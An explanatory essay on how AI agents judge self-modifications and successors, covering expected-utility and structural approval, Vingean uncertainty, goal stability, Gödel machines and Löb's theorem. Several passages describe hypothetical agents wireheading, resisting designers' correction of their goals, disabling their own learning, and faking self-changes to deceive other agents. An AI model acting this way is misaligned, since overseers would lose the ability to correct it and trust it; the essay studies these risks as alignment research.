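# Trusting a successor agent: judging its expected behaviour or judging the change that produces it

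## The decision to approve a successor and the two tests for it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), any agent that is part of its own environment and has versatile enough means of acting can in principle modify itself. For example, a program with write access to its own files can edit its code. An agent can also build a new agent and hand the work over to it. In both cases a successor will act in place of the original agent, and someone has to decide beforehand whether to allow it.

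The predecessor is the agent that decides whether to approve a successor. The successor is the agent that acts afterwards, whether the predecessor built it from scratch or became it by changing itself. A self-modification is a change an agent makes to its own code, weights (the numbers a trained model has learned), memory, goals or improvement procedure (the system it uses to propose, evaluate and install changes).

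The word "successor" covers both a new machine and an altered old one. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) defend this usage in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. They argue that when an agent is itself part of the world, its future self is just another part of its environment, so building a successor that shares your goals is fundamentally the same task as keeping your own goals the same over time. They count three settings as forms of this task: a human building an AI system to help with human goals, an agent making sure that it can trust its later selves, and an AI system building something more intelligent than itself. They also compare the task to royal succession. In all of these cases, the predecessor has complete power over what the successor will be until it gives its approval. After that, the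 more capable successor has the advantage.

### A warehouse agent and its possible successors

Suppose an agent draws up a large warehouse's daily schedule of orders, staff, forklifts and loading docks. Its written objective penalises late orders and overtime, and forbids any schedule that puts people and forklifts in the same aisle at once. The agent's planner searches for schedules, and its evaluator scores each candidate against the objective. The evaluator also scores any proposed replacement for the agent. Both components rely on a neural network that estimates how long jobs take. The agent keeps logs of the schedules it ran and how they turned out. It may install one of three successors.

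| Successor | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| A | The planner, which now searches faster | Objective, evaluator, network |
| B | The network's weights, retrained on the agent's own logs | All program code and the written objective |
| C | The planner, which is new, and the evaluator, which is rewritten | The network and the wording of the objective, though new code now applies it |

Everitt and colleagues' title distinguishes an agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, from its utility function, the measure by which it ranks outcomes. A changes only the policy. C changes the part of the warehouse agent that serves as its utility function. B is harder to classify because the evaluator also uses the network, so new weights could change the evaluator's scores even though its code stays the same.

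### The two rules

Write $s$ for the predecessor, $m$ for a proposed change and $m(s)$ for the successor that results. Behavioural authorization is approval because of what the successor will do:

$$\text{approve } m \iff \mathbb{E}_s[\,U_s \mid \text{run } m(s)\,] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_s[\,U_s \mid \text{run } s\,]$$

The predecessor must expect at least as much utility from running the successor as from not changing. It calculates this using its own beliefs and its own utility function, $U_s$, so a successor with different goals does not rate higher merely for satisfying them.

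Transformation authorization is approval because of the kind of change that produces the successor:

$$\text{approve } m \iff m \in \mathrm{Adm}(s)$$

Here $\mathrm{Adm}(s)$ is the class of admissible changes, which are those that preserve some stated property regardless of forecast outcomes. The formula doesn't specify the property, so someone has to supply it before the rule can be applied.

Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose the warehouse agent gives A a 98 per cent chance of saving 5 units of cost a day and a 2 per cent chance of a fault that costs 100. The expected gain is $0.98 \times 5 - 0.02 \times 100 = 2.9$, so under the behavioural rule the agent installs A. If the chance of the fault rose above $5/105$, about 4.8 per cent, the agent would keep its old planner. Under the transformation rule, the agent would use none of these numbers. It would look at what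 A replaces and check whether replacements of that sort are in the class.

Either rule can produce a false approval, which lets a bad successor run, or a false rejection, which turns a good one away.

A behavioural test can use several kinds of evidence. The predecessor may forecast results from a model of the warehouse, run the successor on last month's orders and observe what happens, or prove something about the results, for instance that no schedule from the new planner will ever put a person and a forklift in the same aisle. Such a proof counts as behavioural because its conclusion concerns what the successor will do, and the approval rests on that conclusion. Much of the theory in this area takes the form of proofs. In a paper whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares review work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors.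 They concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but defend the approach as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

### Vinge's difficulty

None of these methods requires the predecessor to predict each action the successor will take. The predecessor usually cannot do this when the successor is more intelligent.

The difficulty is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, opens with a passage in which Vinge recalls trying to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out what a much cleverer character would do, an author would already have to be that clever.

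The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997 (*Chess and Informatics*). If one of Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its move in any position, that programmer could have played those moves against Kasparov and done as well as Deep Blue. None of the programmers was a world champion, so none of them could predict the moves. They also couldn't have typed in a good move for every position. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that there are too many positions, and that a program built that way would have played no better than the people who entered the moves.

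The programmers were justified in expecting Deep Blue to steer the board towards positions that count as wins under the rules of chess, but they could not predict from this how it would answer a particular attack on its king.

You can have a well-founded belief about how a game will end without building it up from beliefs about the moves, as a thought experiment from Arbital shows. You are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you write down a probability for every legal move. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each of them 5 per cent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the probabilities you wrote down. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, this suggests that the move is good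 for a reason you missed, and you should lower your estimate of your chances. An unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably just a bad move. Your expectation that Deep Blue will win therefore comes from knowing how it chooses its moves, not from your forecast of them.

The claim does not apply to a game simple enough for everyone to know the best play, because a cleverer player cannot surprise anyone in such a game. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also says only that the programmers cannot predict the moves "without machine aid". A reader objects on that page that a person could in principle find every move by working through Deep Blue's computations on paper, but grants that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. That seems right, and it means the principle is about how much time and thought the predictor has. A predecessor can always find out what its successor does in a given situation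 by running it, but this is a test of the successor, and it covers only the situations that someone thought to try.

Fallenstein and Soares use the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning abstractly about a smarter agent's results without being able to predict its particular actions. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of driving to an unfamiliar city, where you plan the route beforehand but not the individual steps, and trust your later self to fill in the rest. That trust has turned out to be hard to define precisely, for reasons found in the formal results on trust between agents.

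Deep Blue also shows how the two tests can be hard to tell apart. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, note that nobody can determine that Deep Blue will beat Kasparov just by inspecting it, but that an inspection might reveal that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones. Someone who reads the code for this purpose is examining structure, which seems to belong to the transformation test. But if the reader then approves Deep Blue because a program that searches for wins will probably win, the approval is still behavioural. Whether an approval is behavioural depends on whether the reader would withdraw it if they stopped expecting a good result, not on the kind of evidence they used.

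### Where the terms come from

The names of the two tests come from David McFadzean, who contrasted them in *Beyond Vingean Reflection*, an essay he self-published in December 2025. The essay is summarized in the *Axio Archive Study* (2026), a collection of notes on his writings compiled that February by a method labelled there as "sequential sub-agent study", so the phrasing in the notes may not be his. According to the summary, McFadzean objects that earlier work replaced exact prediction with abstract prediction but still approved successors because of anticipated outcomes. He wants to remove prediction from the decision entirely. In his view, an agent authorizes transformations of itself and has to establish only that the transformation preserves a core he calls the Sovereign Kernel.

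The essay was one of several pieces written in quick succession. *Boundary Conditions for Self‑Modification* (2025), dated 13 December, had already posed the question of which self-modifications preserve agency and which collapse it. Two companion papers followed within the week, and both list ChatGPT 5.2, OpenAI's language model, as McFadzean's co-author. The archive covers them in *I.1 — Reflective Stability and the Sovereign Kernel* and *Structural Alignment I — Notes*. McFadzean saw a danger in writing with language models. In *Against Vibe Alignment* (2025), he warned that they smooth away an argument's difficulties, and that a theory can then feel complete without having been tested against anything outside it. He thought his own particular risk was sliding from "these architectures fail under these assumptions" to the much larger claim that every workable architecture must look like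 his.

The distinction does not depend on the theory, and the idea behind it predates the names. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that because computer code runs in an almost perfectly deterministic setting, strong guarantees might be possible about an agent's motivations, including how it rewrites itself, even if nobody can prove that its tactics in the outside world will succeed. They thought this difference was important because an agent whose tactic fails can revise its picture of the world and try again, while an agent that rewrites itself may have to make a million code changes in a row without a catastrophic error.

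### What the predecessor must know about A, B and C

A is the easiest case under either rule. Behavioural authorization requires the warehouse agent to know whether the new planner's schedules score at least as well as the old planner's. It can replay a few months of orders through both, or look for a proof that the new search never returns a lower-scoring schedule in the same time. The scores are comparable because the evaluator stays the same. Transformation authorization requires a class of admissible changes and a way of checking membership. If the class is "changes that replace the planner and leave the rest alone", the agent can check membership mostly by comparing files. It must also make sure that the new planner cannot write to the evaluator once it is running, because the change could then affect more than the planner. The agent does not need to know whether A's schedules are good,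 so a poor planner would pass as easily as a good one. In McFadzean's scheme, the agent deals with this by ranking the admissible changes afterwards and choosing among them.

Comparing B's files with the old agent's reveals very little, because the code is identical and a great many weights have changed. To authorize B by its behaviour, the agent must estimate how B will schedule orders unlike those it trained on. The logs are an awkward basis for this estimate because they record only the results of schedules the old agent chose, not those it passed over. The agent must also score B's expected behaviour with its old weights, in case retraining has shifted the evaluator. To authorize B by the change that produced it, the agent needs a class defined by procedure: which logs went in, what the training rewarded, and perhaps how far the weights were free to move. It then needs some reason, which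 it cannot find in the finished network, to believe that this kind of retraining preserves the property in question.

C raises a problem that A does not, because it changes the evaluator, the component that would ordinarily judge the change. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) makes the general point in algebraic terms: modification requires something outside the operation, and when self-modification extends to that outside thing, the classical self-referential structure collapses. Under the behavioural rule, the warehouse agent has to score C with its present evaluator, since a high score that the rewritten evaluator gave itself would not be evidence in C's favour. The agent also has to forecast more than C's schedules. C's evaluator will score C's possible replacements, so the consequences of installing C include every later successor that C would approve and the present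 agent would have rejected.

Under the transformation rule, the decision on C depends on which changes the class admits. An engineer who admits only changes that leave the evaluator alone can reject C without opening the new code. McFadzean defines the class differently. In the archive's notes on the whole series, *Sequence 12* (2026), the admissible changes include restructuring an agent's utilities and refining its values, while the inadmissible ones include erasing its model of itself and disabling its ability to revise its preferences. That list does not rule out every rewritten evaluator, so the predecessor has to find out what the new code can still do. McFadzean and his co-author are stricter about the part of the evaluator that checks proposed changes. They either forbid changes to it or allow them only under upgrade rules designed to keep the checker from ever passing a change that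 lacks the required property.

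## Judging a successor by the outcomes expected from it

An agent that applies the expected-utility rule can score the future with the wrong utility function, or it can forecast the future as though the change would not affect its later choices. The warehouse agent risks both mistakes with C.

### Three ways to value a change

Everitt and colleagues worked out what happens to agents that make these mistakes. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other installs the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. To stay as it is, an agent reinstalls what it has. At each step the agent earns a utility between 0 and 1, which it multiplies by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, for every step of delay. Its total discounted utility is therefore at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9.

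Write $h$ for the history so far, $a$ for the action, and $h'$ for the history after the action and the world's response. The agent's present utility function is $u_t$, and the action may replace it with $u_{t+1}$. Its present policy is $\pi$, and the action may replace that with $\pi_{t+1}$. $V$ stands for the value of everything that happens afterwards. Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions:

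$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t}(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi}(h')\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t}(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\right]$$

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1 by typing a certain command instead of a move.

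A hedonistic agent values each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It types the command because every future then scores 1 at every step, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which no other plan can beat. After that it has no reason to play well. In the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep receiving that score, and it might be hard to stop.

An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions. It gives the same value to any two actions that make the same chess move, even if one also installs a successor that loses every game. It may therefore damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues think designers typically get such an agent when they build in the assumption that actions affect only the outside world.

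A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts later actions from the policy that the change would install. It expects a successor with a constant utility function to win fewer games. That outcome scores lower by its present function, so it doesn't type the command.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Predicts later choices from | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have | The present policy | A successor that is trivially easy to satisfy |
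| Ignorant | Its present utility function | The present policy | Any successor, as readily as no change |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it would install | Only successors that do as well by the present utility function |

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every later policy the agent adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. An agent that has chosen optimally so far would not install a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so this one lapse would make the successor's expected score lower than the original policy's. The same argument applies to the next successor. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to.

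They concede that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly a tautology, since they measure performance by the original utility function, which the agent maximizes. The theorem still rules out a gradual decline through a series of approved changes, at least for a perfect optimizer. It doesn't help if the original utility function was bad, and it doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the program that reports the state of the chessboard.

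Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) had already proved a related result, that an optimal agent never replaces its policy. The proof assumes that the agent discounts at a constant rate, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes only for a strict improvement. A successor could score higher than the present agent only by making a better choice after at least one observation. No successor can do this, because the present agent already makes the best available choice after every observation, including the choice of what to become. Everitt and colleagues point out that the result also holds for ignorant agents, which see every modification as a tie and therefore never change under Hibbard's rule. Their own theorem lets the agent break ties in any way.

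Hibbard argues that his result still allows an agent to improve its own model of the world, by comparing models with its record of what happened. The agent can't recognize a better model by forecasting, because its forecasts come from the model it already has. This matters for B, whose retrained network is a new model of how long jobs take. Suppose the old network predicts that a pallet takes four minutes to unload and B's network predicts six. A forecast made with the old network will show B wasting two minutes on every pallet. If B's estimate is right, the agent can learn this only from its logs.

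### Refusing the murder pill

*Preference stability*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, makes the same argument informally with a thought experiment about Gandhi. Gandhi does not want people to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill. If he knows what the pill does, he expects that taking it will lead him to murder people, which he regards as bad, so he refuses. In the same way, an agent that always chooses whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips will refuse to become an agent that doesn't want paperclips.

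The argument works only if Gandhi is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense. A hedonistic Gandhi would take the pill if he expected to be more satisfied as a murderer than he is now. An ignorant Gandhi might take it because he expects to behave as he always has. Gandhi must also know what the pill does. *Preference stability* describes less capable agents that don't understand which changes lead to which outcomes. Such an agent may want an improvement that preserves its preferences but be unable to identify one.

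Some philosophers deny that an agent with a goal has any reason to keep it. The LessWrong post *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* defends a paper that takes this view, and a critic in the discussion retells one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. If she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish, and she doesn't press it. The paper concludes that she never acts irrationally, because she works towards the goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second. The critic answers that her decision not to press the button is irrational, because she still has the goal when she makes it and keeping the goal is necessary for painting the wall.

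Another participant observes that the answer depends on what the agent maximizes. Let $V_t$ be the agent's values at time $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the world. An agent that maximizes $\sum_t V_{0}(s_t)$ judges every later state by its present values and will protect them. An agent that maximizes $\sum_t V_t(s_t)$ judges each state by the values it will have then, and would switch to an easy goal at once if it could. The post's writer claims only that pursuing a goal rationally does not by itself require an agent to keep that goal. He says he is not describing hedonistic agents or predicting that AI systems will change their goals. If the writer is right, Gandhi's refusal depends on his judging the future by his present values, which not every agent with goals must do.

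An agent that judges a successor by the outcomes it expects will protect a bad goal as firmly as a good one. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) argues that an improving agent that misunderstands general relativity will probably correct the mistake as it gets better at understanding the world. But an agent that wants paperclips instead of human flourishing will keep that goal, because by its own standards it has made no mistake. He thinks the same is true of an agent's decision theory and its prior probabilities, the beliefs it holds before it has any evidence.

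Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the realistic agent has drawbacks. If the designers wrote the utility function incorrectly and want to replace it, the agent will resist. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove any rule that makes it explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

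*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs goals that lead an agent to accept updates. Such an agent might still create another agent that doesn't accept them, so the paper calls a goal recursively corrigible only if any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. The paper also guards against goals that give an agent a reason to seek a change of goal. The test is to suppose that a future with a changed goal can never count for more than the same future with the goal preserved. If this cap alters which actions are best, the original goal was rewarding the agent for changing it.

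### Approving a different kind of agent

Choosing a successor by expected utility does not guarantee that the successor will keep the agent's other properties, such as how it makes decisions. In some settings, it does not guarantee that the successor will keep the agent's utility function either.

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level, while a maximizer always takes the best option. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a LessWrong post, argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its level by becoming a maximizer. A commenter gave an example in which the satisficer has to do this. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to toss a coin on a game show. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer she can't turn down the 9, because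 it meets her target, so before the toss she expects only $\tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 9 = 8.5$. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and expect $\tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 10 = 9$, so Sally reaches her target only if she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

One commenter objected that if Sally could choose a whole strategy in advance, she would plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite herself. Others argued that a proper satisficer gets no benefit from paperclips beyond the ninth, so Sally expects 8.5 whether or not she changes and has no reason to change. The post's author replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. Both sides came to see this as a dispute over words, but it shows that a satisficer needs a further rule for choosing among acceptable options. Without one, it may approve either a satisficer or a maximizer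 as its successor whenever both reach its target.

An agent may also abandon its decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates an option by what it would cause, not by what it is evidence for (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). Its best-known difficulty is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The agent's choice cannot change the boxes' contents, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. An agent that does so usually gets only the thousand.

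Suppose the agent learns on Monday that the predictor will examine it on Tuesday. Replacing itself on Monday with a successor that takes one box will cause the predictor to fill the box, so causal decision theory recommends that the agent stop using causal decision theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) reaches this conclusion for an agent that is about to face copies of itself, and extends it to any similar situation that an agent can foresee. The successor it approves will do well in problems that begin after the change, but will still do badly in problems that began earlier. If the predictor had examined the agent on Sunday, nothing the agent did on Monday could affect the prediction, and the successor would still take both boxes.

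The agent may not need to change if it has the right beliefs about whether it is in a simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) start from the idea that an agent facing Newcomb's problem might be inside a simulation the predictor is running to decide whether to fill the box. Taking one box could then cause the predictor to fill it, so causal decision theory might recommend that choice. They prove that under certain conditions the policies the theory recommends include the one the agent would have chosen in advance.

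An agent can even have a good reason to change its utility function. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, consider two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them visibly changes itself so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. If both do this, neither gets anything. An agent may also be unable to win someone's cooperation with a promise, because both sides know it will have no reason to keep the promise later. It can make the promise credible by changing itself so that it would hate to break its word.

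Miller and colleagues think an agent will make such a change only if it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how others treat it, and others can observe at least part of its utility function. They add that the agent can't get the same result by keeping its old utility function and acting as the new one would direct, because the other agents respond to the change itself. The agent would therefore do even better if it could fool the others into believing in a change it had not made, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

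A comment on a LessWrong post by erratio describes a friendlier exchange. Alex is a talented painter who wants the world to contain good music, and Beth is a talented composer who wants it to contain good paintings. The commenter expects them to trade values. They could instead agree to work toward each other's goals, so trading values seems necessary only if neither can rely on the other to keep the agreement.

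None of this contradicts the theorems. Everitt and colleagues assume that the world's responses do not depend on which modifications the agent makes, and Hibbard assumes that the environment cannot read the agent's program. Newcomb's predictor and the bargaining opponent both break these assumptions, because their actions depend on how the agent is built. A realistic agent facing either of them may approve a successor with a different decision theory or utility function, and may be right to do so by its present values.

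### When a change of kind is a fault

Such a change is a fault only if something of value depended on the property that the agent gave up. Nobody loses when an agent drops causal decision theory before meeting a predictor, if people valued the theory only for its results. But suppose the warehouse's owner deliberately built a satisficing agent, which accepts any schedule below a certain cost, because an agent that pursued every possible saving would exhaust the staff. The written objective does not mention exhaustion, so if the agent replaces itself with a maximizer, its decision is correct by that objective but bad for the staff.

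*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) draws on work by Wang and colleagues to argue that changes which raise an agent's expected performance can undermine the statistical conditions it needs for later learning. For instance, if an agent keeps enlarging the range of hypotheses it can represent, it may no longer be able to learn anything general from a limited number of corrections. An agent that forecast far enough ahead might weigh this loss against the change, but it would have to predict which corrections it was going to need.

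A series of changes can also end badly even if the agent correctly approves each one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance. To make it binding, each changes its utility function to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally, and each expects to gain by its original standard. They then meet an unforeseen third agent, which loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new utility functions, the extra thumbtacks they could make together outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The original paperclip maximizer now wants to eliminate paperclips, although it approved each change by the utility function it had at the time.

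Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip maximizer should have accepted the first change only if it also gained a strong aversion to any later change that would be a loss by its original utility function. An agent that did this every time it changed would have to satisfy all its past utility functions before changing again. Its allies also have a reason to want these safeguards, because they will trust its new values less if it can easily abandon them.

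### Agents that optimize imperfectly

The theorems also assume a perfect optimizer. Such an agent would gain little from the warehouse's successor A, since a faster search can't improve on choices that are already the best available. A real agent wants A because its own search is limited. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) puts imperfect agents into the model built by Everitt and colleagues. It considers four imperfections, each limited in size. The agent may choose slightly suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future too heavily.

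The table gives the most utility that an agent able to modify itself can lose to each imperfection from step $t$ onwards, with figures for $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$. An agent could lose at most 10. The error in choosing actions is an error in total future utility, while the errors in the utility function and the beliefs apply at every step, so the losses are best compared by how they change over time.

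| Imperfection | Worst-case loss | With the figures above |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice of actions | $\min\left(\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\; 1/(1-\gamma)\right)$ | 0.01 at step 1, 1.94 at step 51, the full 10 from step 67 |
| Wrong utility function | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong beliefs | $2/(1-\gamma) - 2/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$ | 1.65 at every step |
| Wrong discount factor | Depends on the agent's factor and the correct one | Does not grow with time |

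Only imperfect choice of actions can make performance deteriorate exponentially. This happens because the agent discounts future losses. If a successor will lose $\delta$ at step $t$, the agent at step 1 counts that loss as $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. An agent that tolerates mistakes of up to $\varepsilon$ may therefore approve a successor that will lose $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at step $t$. With the figures above, the agent could install a successor that works perfectly for 66 steps and then fails completely, because at the time of the choice it counts that failure as an error of less than a hundredth of a unit.

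An agent that optimizes perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge never installs a successor that looks worse by its own standards. Those standards stay almost correct, so its later choices are no further off than its first ones.

Tětek and colleagues prove a worst-case result, and they stress that not every imperfect agent will do this badly. They let the agent make any modification at any time and give people no way to correct it. The loss also matters only to someone who cares about the distant future for its own sake. If the discounting reflects what people really want, the agent has lost at most $\varepsilon$. If designers discount only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, the later losses are real. It isn't clear that knowing its own limits would help an agent, since any reasoning about them is open to the same error. When Tětek and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to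 zero, they recover the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats both papers' results as conditional on their assumptions.

### A choice that depends on two percentage points

The warehouse agent can make a smaller error than any of these and still choose the wrong successor. Suppose it puts the value of keeping itself for another year at 100 and the value of installing A at 110. B is worth 130 if retraining went well. If B has a serious fault, such as badly underestimating how long it takes to clear an aisle, it is worth −500. With a 5 per cent chance of a fault, B's expected value is

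$$0.95 \times 130 + 0.05 \times (-500) = 98.5$$

and the agent rejects it, since even staying as it is would be better. With a 3 per cent chance, the value is

$$0.97 \times 130 + 0.03 \times (-500) = 111.1$$

and B becomes the best choice, ahead of A. In general B is worth $130 - 630p$, where $p$ is the chance of a fault. B beats A if $p$ is below about 3.2 per cent and beats no change if $p$ is below about 4.8 per cent. Every percentage point moves B's value by 6.3, which is more than half the difference between A and no change.

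The agent would have to know $p$ quite precisely to make this choice, and it's hard to see how it could. If it had retrained its network a thousand times in the same way and found thirty faulty results, it could use that rate, but it has retrained only once. It is also uncertain how bad a fault would be. If a faulty B were worth −600 instead of −500, the expected value of installing B at $p$ = 3 per cent would be 108.1, and the agent should install A.

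The agent's doubt about B is partly about orders that have not arrived yet and partly about B itself, whose weights the agent has on file. The doubt about B itself comes from limited calculation rather than missing information, like the programmers' doubt about Deep Blue's moves. In the scheme of Tětek and colleagues, it probably counts as imperfect optimization, the flaw whose harm can grow exponentially.

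## Trusting a successor whose actions cannot be predicted

If the warehouse agent could prove that B's schedules will always keep people and forklifts apart, it could rely on B to do that without estimating B's fault rate or knowing any of the schedules. For more than twenty years, researchers have tried to work out when an agent can prove such things about a more capable successor.

### The Gödel machine

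In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes his design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with a problem solver (possibly a poor one), a proof searcher, and a list of axioms, which are statements its proofs may take for granted. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber explains that the axioms describe the hardware, the original software, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function such as total future reward. The searcher works through pairs of candidate proofs and programs until it finds a proof that installing the program will increase utility, and the machine then installs it.

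Write $\mathrm{Ax}$ for the axioms, $p$ for a candidate program and $\vdash$ for "prove". The rule is then

$$\text{install } p \iff \mathrm{Ax} \vdash \; \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{install } p \text{ now}] > \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{keep the present software}]$$

Keeping the present software means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Suppose such a machine runs a warehouse and could install a rewrite that cuts costs by 5 units a day. It expects another week of searching to turn up a rewrite that saves 20, but it couldn't install that one after installing the first. It can't prove that installing the first rewrite now is better than continuing to search, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that it never accepts a small gain that blocks a larger one. This holds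 even for a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher.

The Gödel machine applies the expected-utility rule with a much higher standard of evidence. A bad forecast can't make it approve a bad change unless its axioms are wrong. But it will reject many good successors, because a change can be useful without anyone being able to prove it. It's hard to see how anyone could prove that B's retrained weights will handle next year's orders better than the old ones.

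Schmidhuber accepts that the machine can achieve a speed-up only if its usefulness can be proved. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), he adds that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. This doesn't follow if humans can recognize an improvement from evidence that falls short of proof. Humans may also accept principles that the machine's axioms leave out, such as the principle that whatever the machine proves is true. The machine would need something like this principle to evaluate a rewrite that keeps a proof searcher, because it would have to decide how far to trust the proofs that the rewritten machine will find. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows that the machine cannot prove the principle.

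### Löb's theorem and the obstacle it creates

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) met this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* when they tried to define an agent that approves successors very similar to itself. They called such agents "tiling" because the design repeats from one generation to the next.

Suppose the predecessor and the successor both reason in a formal system $T$, which includes ordinary arithmetic. Each may issue a schedule only after proving in $T$ that the schedule is safe. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ contains a proof of $\varphi$", and let $b$ be any schedule. The predecessor would like to argue as follows:

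1. The successor issues $b$ only if it has proved in $T$ that $b$ is safe. The predecessor can confirm this by reading the successor's code.
2. So if the successor issues $b$, then $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b)$.
3. $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b) \to \text{Safe}(b)$.
4. So if the successor issues $b$, then $b$ is safe.

Line 3 looks harmless, since the predecessor already acts on its own proofs in $T$. But acting on a proof you have found is different from proving that every proof anyone could find is correct. Löb's theorem states:

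$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

The predecessor can therefore prove line 3 for a schedule only if it can already prove that the schedule is safe. It doesn't know which schedules the successor will issue, so it needs line 3 for all of them, including the dangerous ones. But if $T$ proved line 3 for a dangerous schedule, $T$ would also prove that the schedule is safe.

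The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about $T$:

- **(a)** If $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $T$ also proves $\Box\varphi$, because checking a proof is a calculation that $T$ can carry out.
- **(b)** $T$ proves $\Box(\varphi \to \psi) \to (\Box\varphi \to \Box\psi)$.
- **(c)** $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \Box\Box\varphi$.

Gödel's method also gives a sentence $L$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box L \to \varphi$. In words, $L$ means "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$". The following lines are all provable in $T$ if line 7 is:

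1. $L \to (\Box L \to \varphi)$, by the definition of $L$
2. $\Box\big(L \to (\Box L \to \varphi)\big)$, from 1 by (a)
3. $\Box L \to \Box(\Box L \to \varphi)$, from 2 by (b)
4. $\Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box\varphi)$, from 3 by (b)
5. $\Box L \to \Box\Box L$, by (c)
6. $\Box L \to \Box\varphi$, from 4 and 5
7. $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, the assumption
8. $\Box L \to \varphi$, from 6 and 7
9. $L$, from 8 by the definition of $L$
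10. $\Box L$, from 9 by (a)
11. $\varphi$, from 8 and 10

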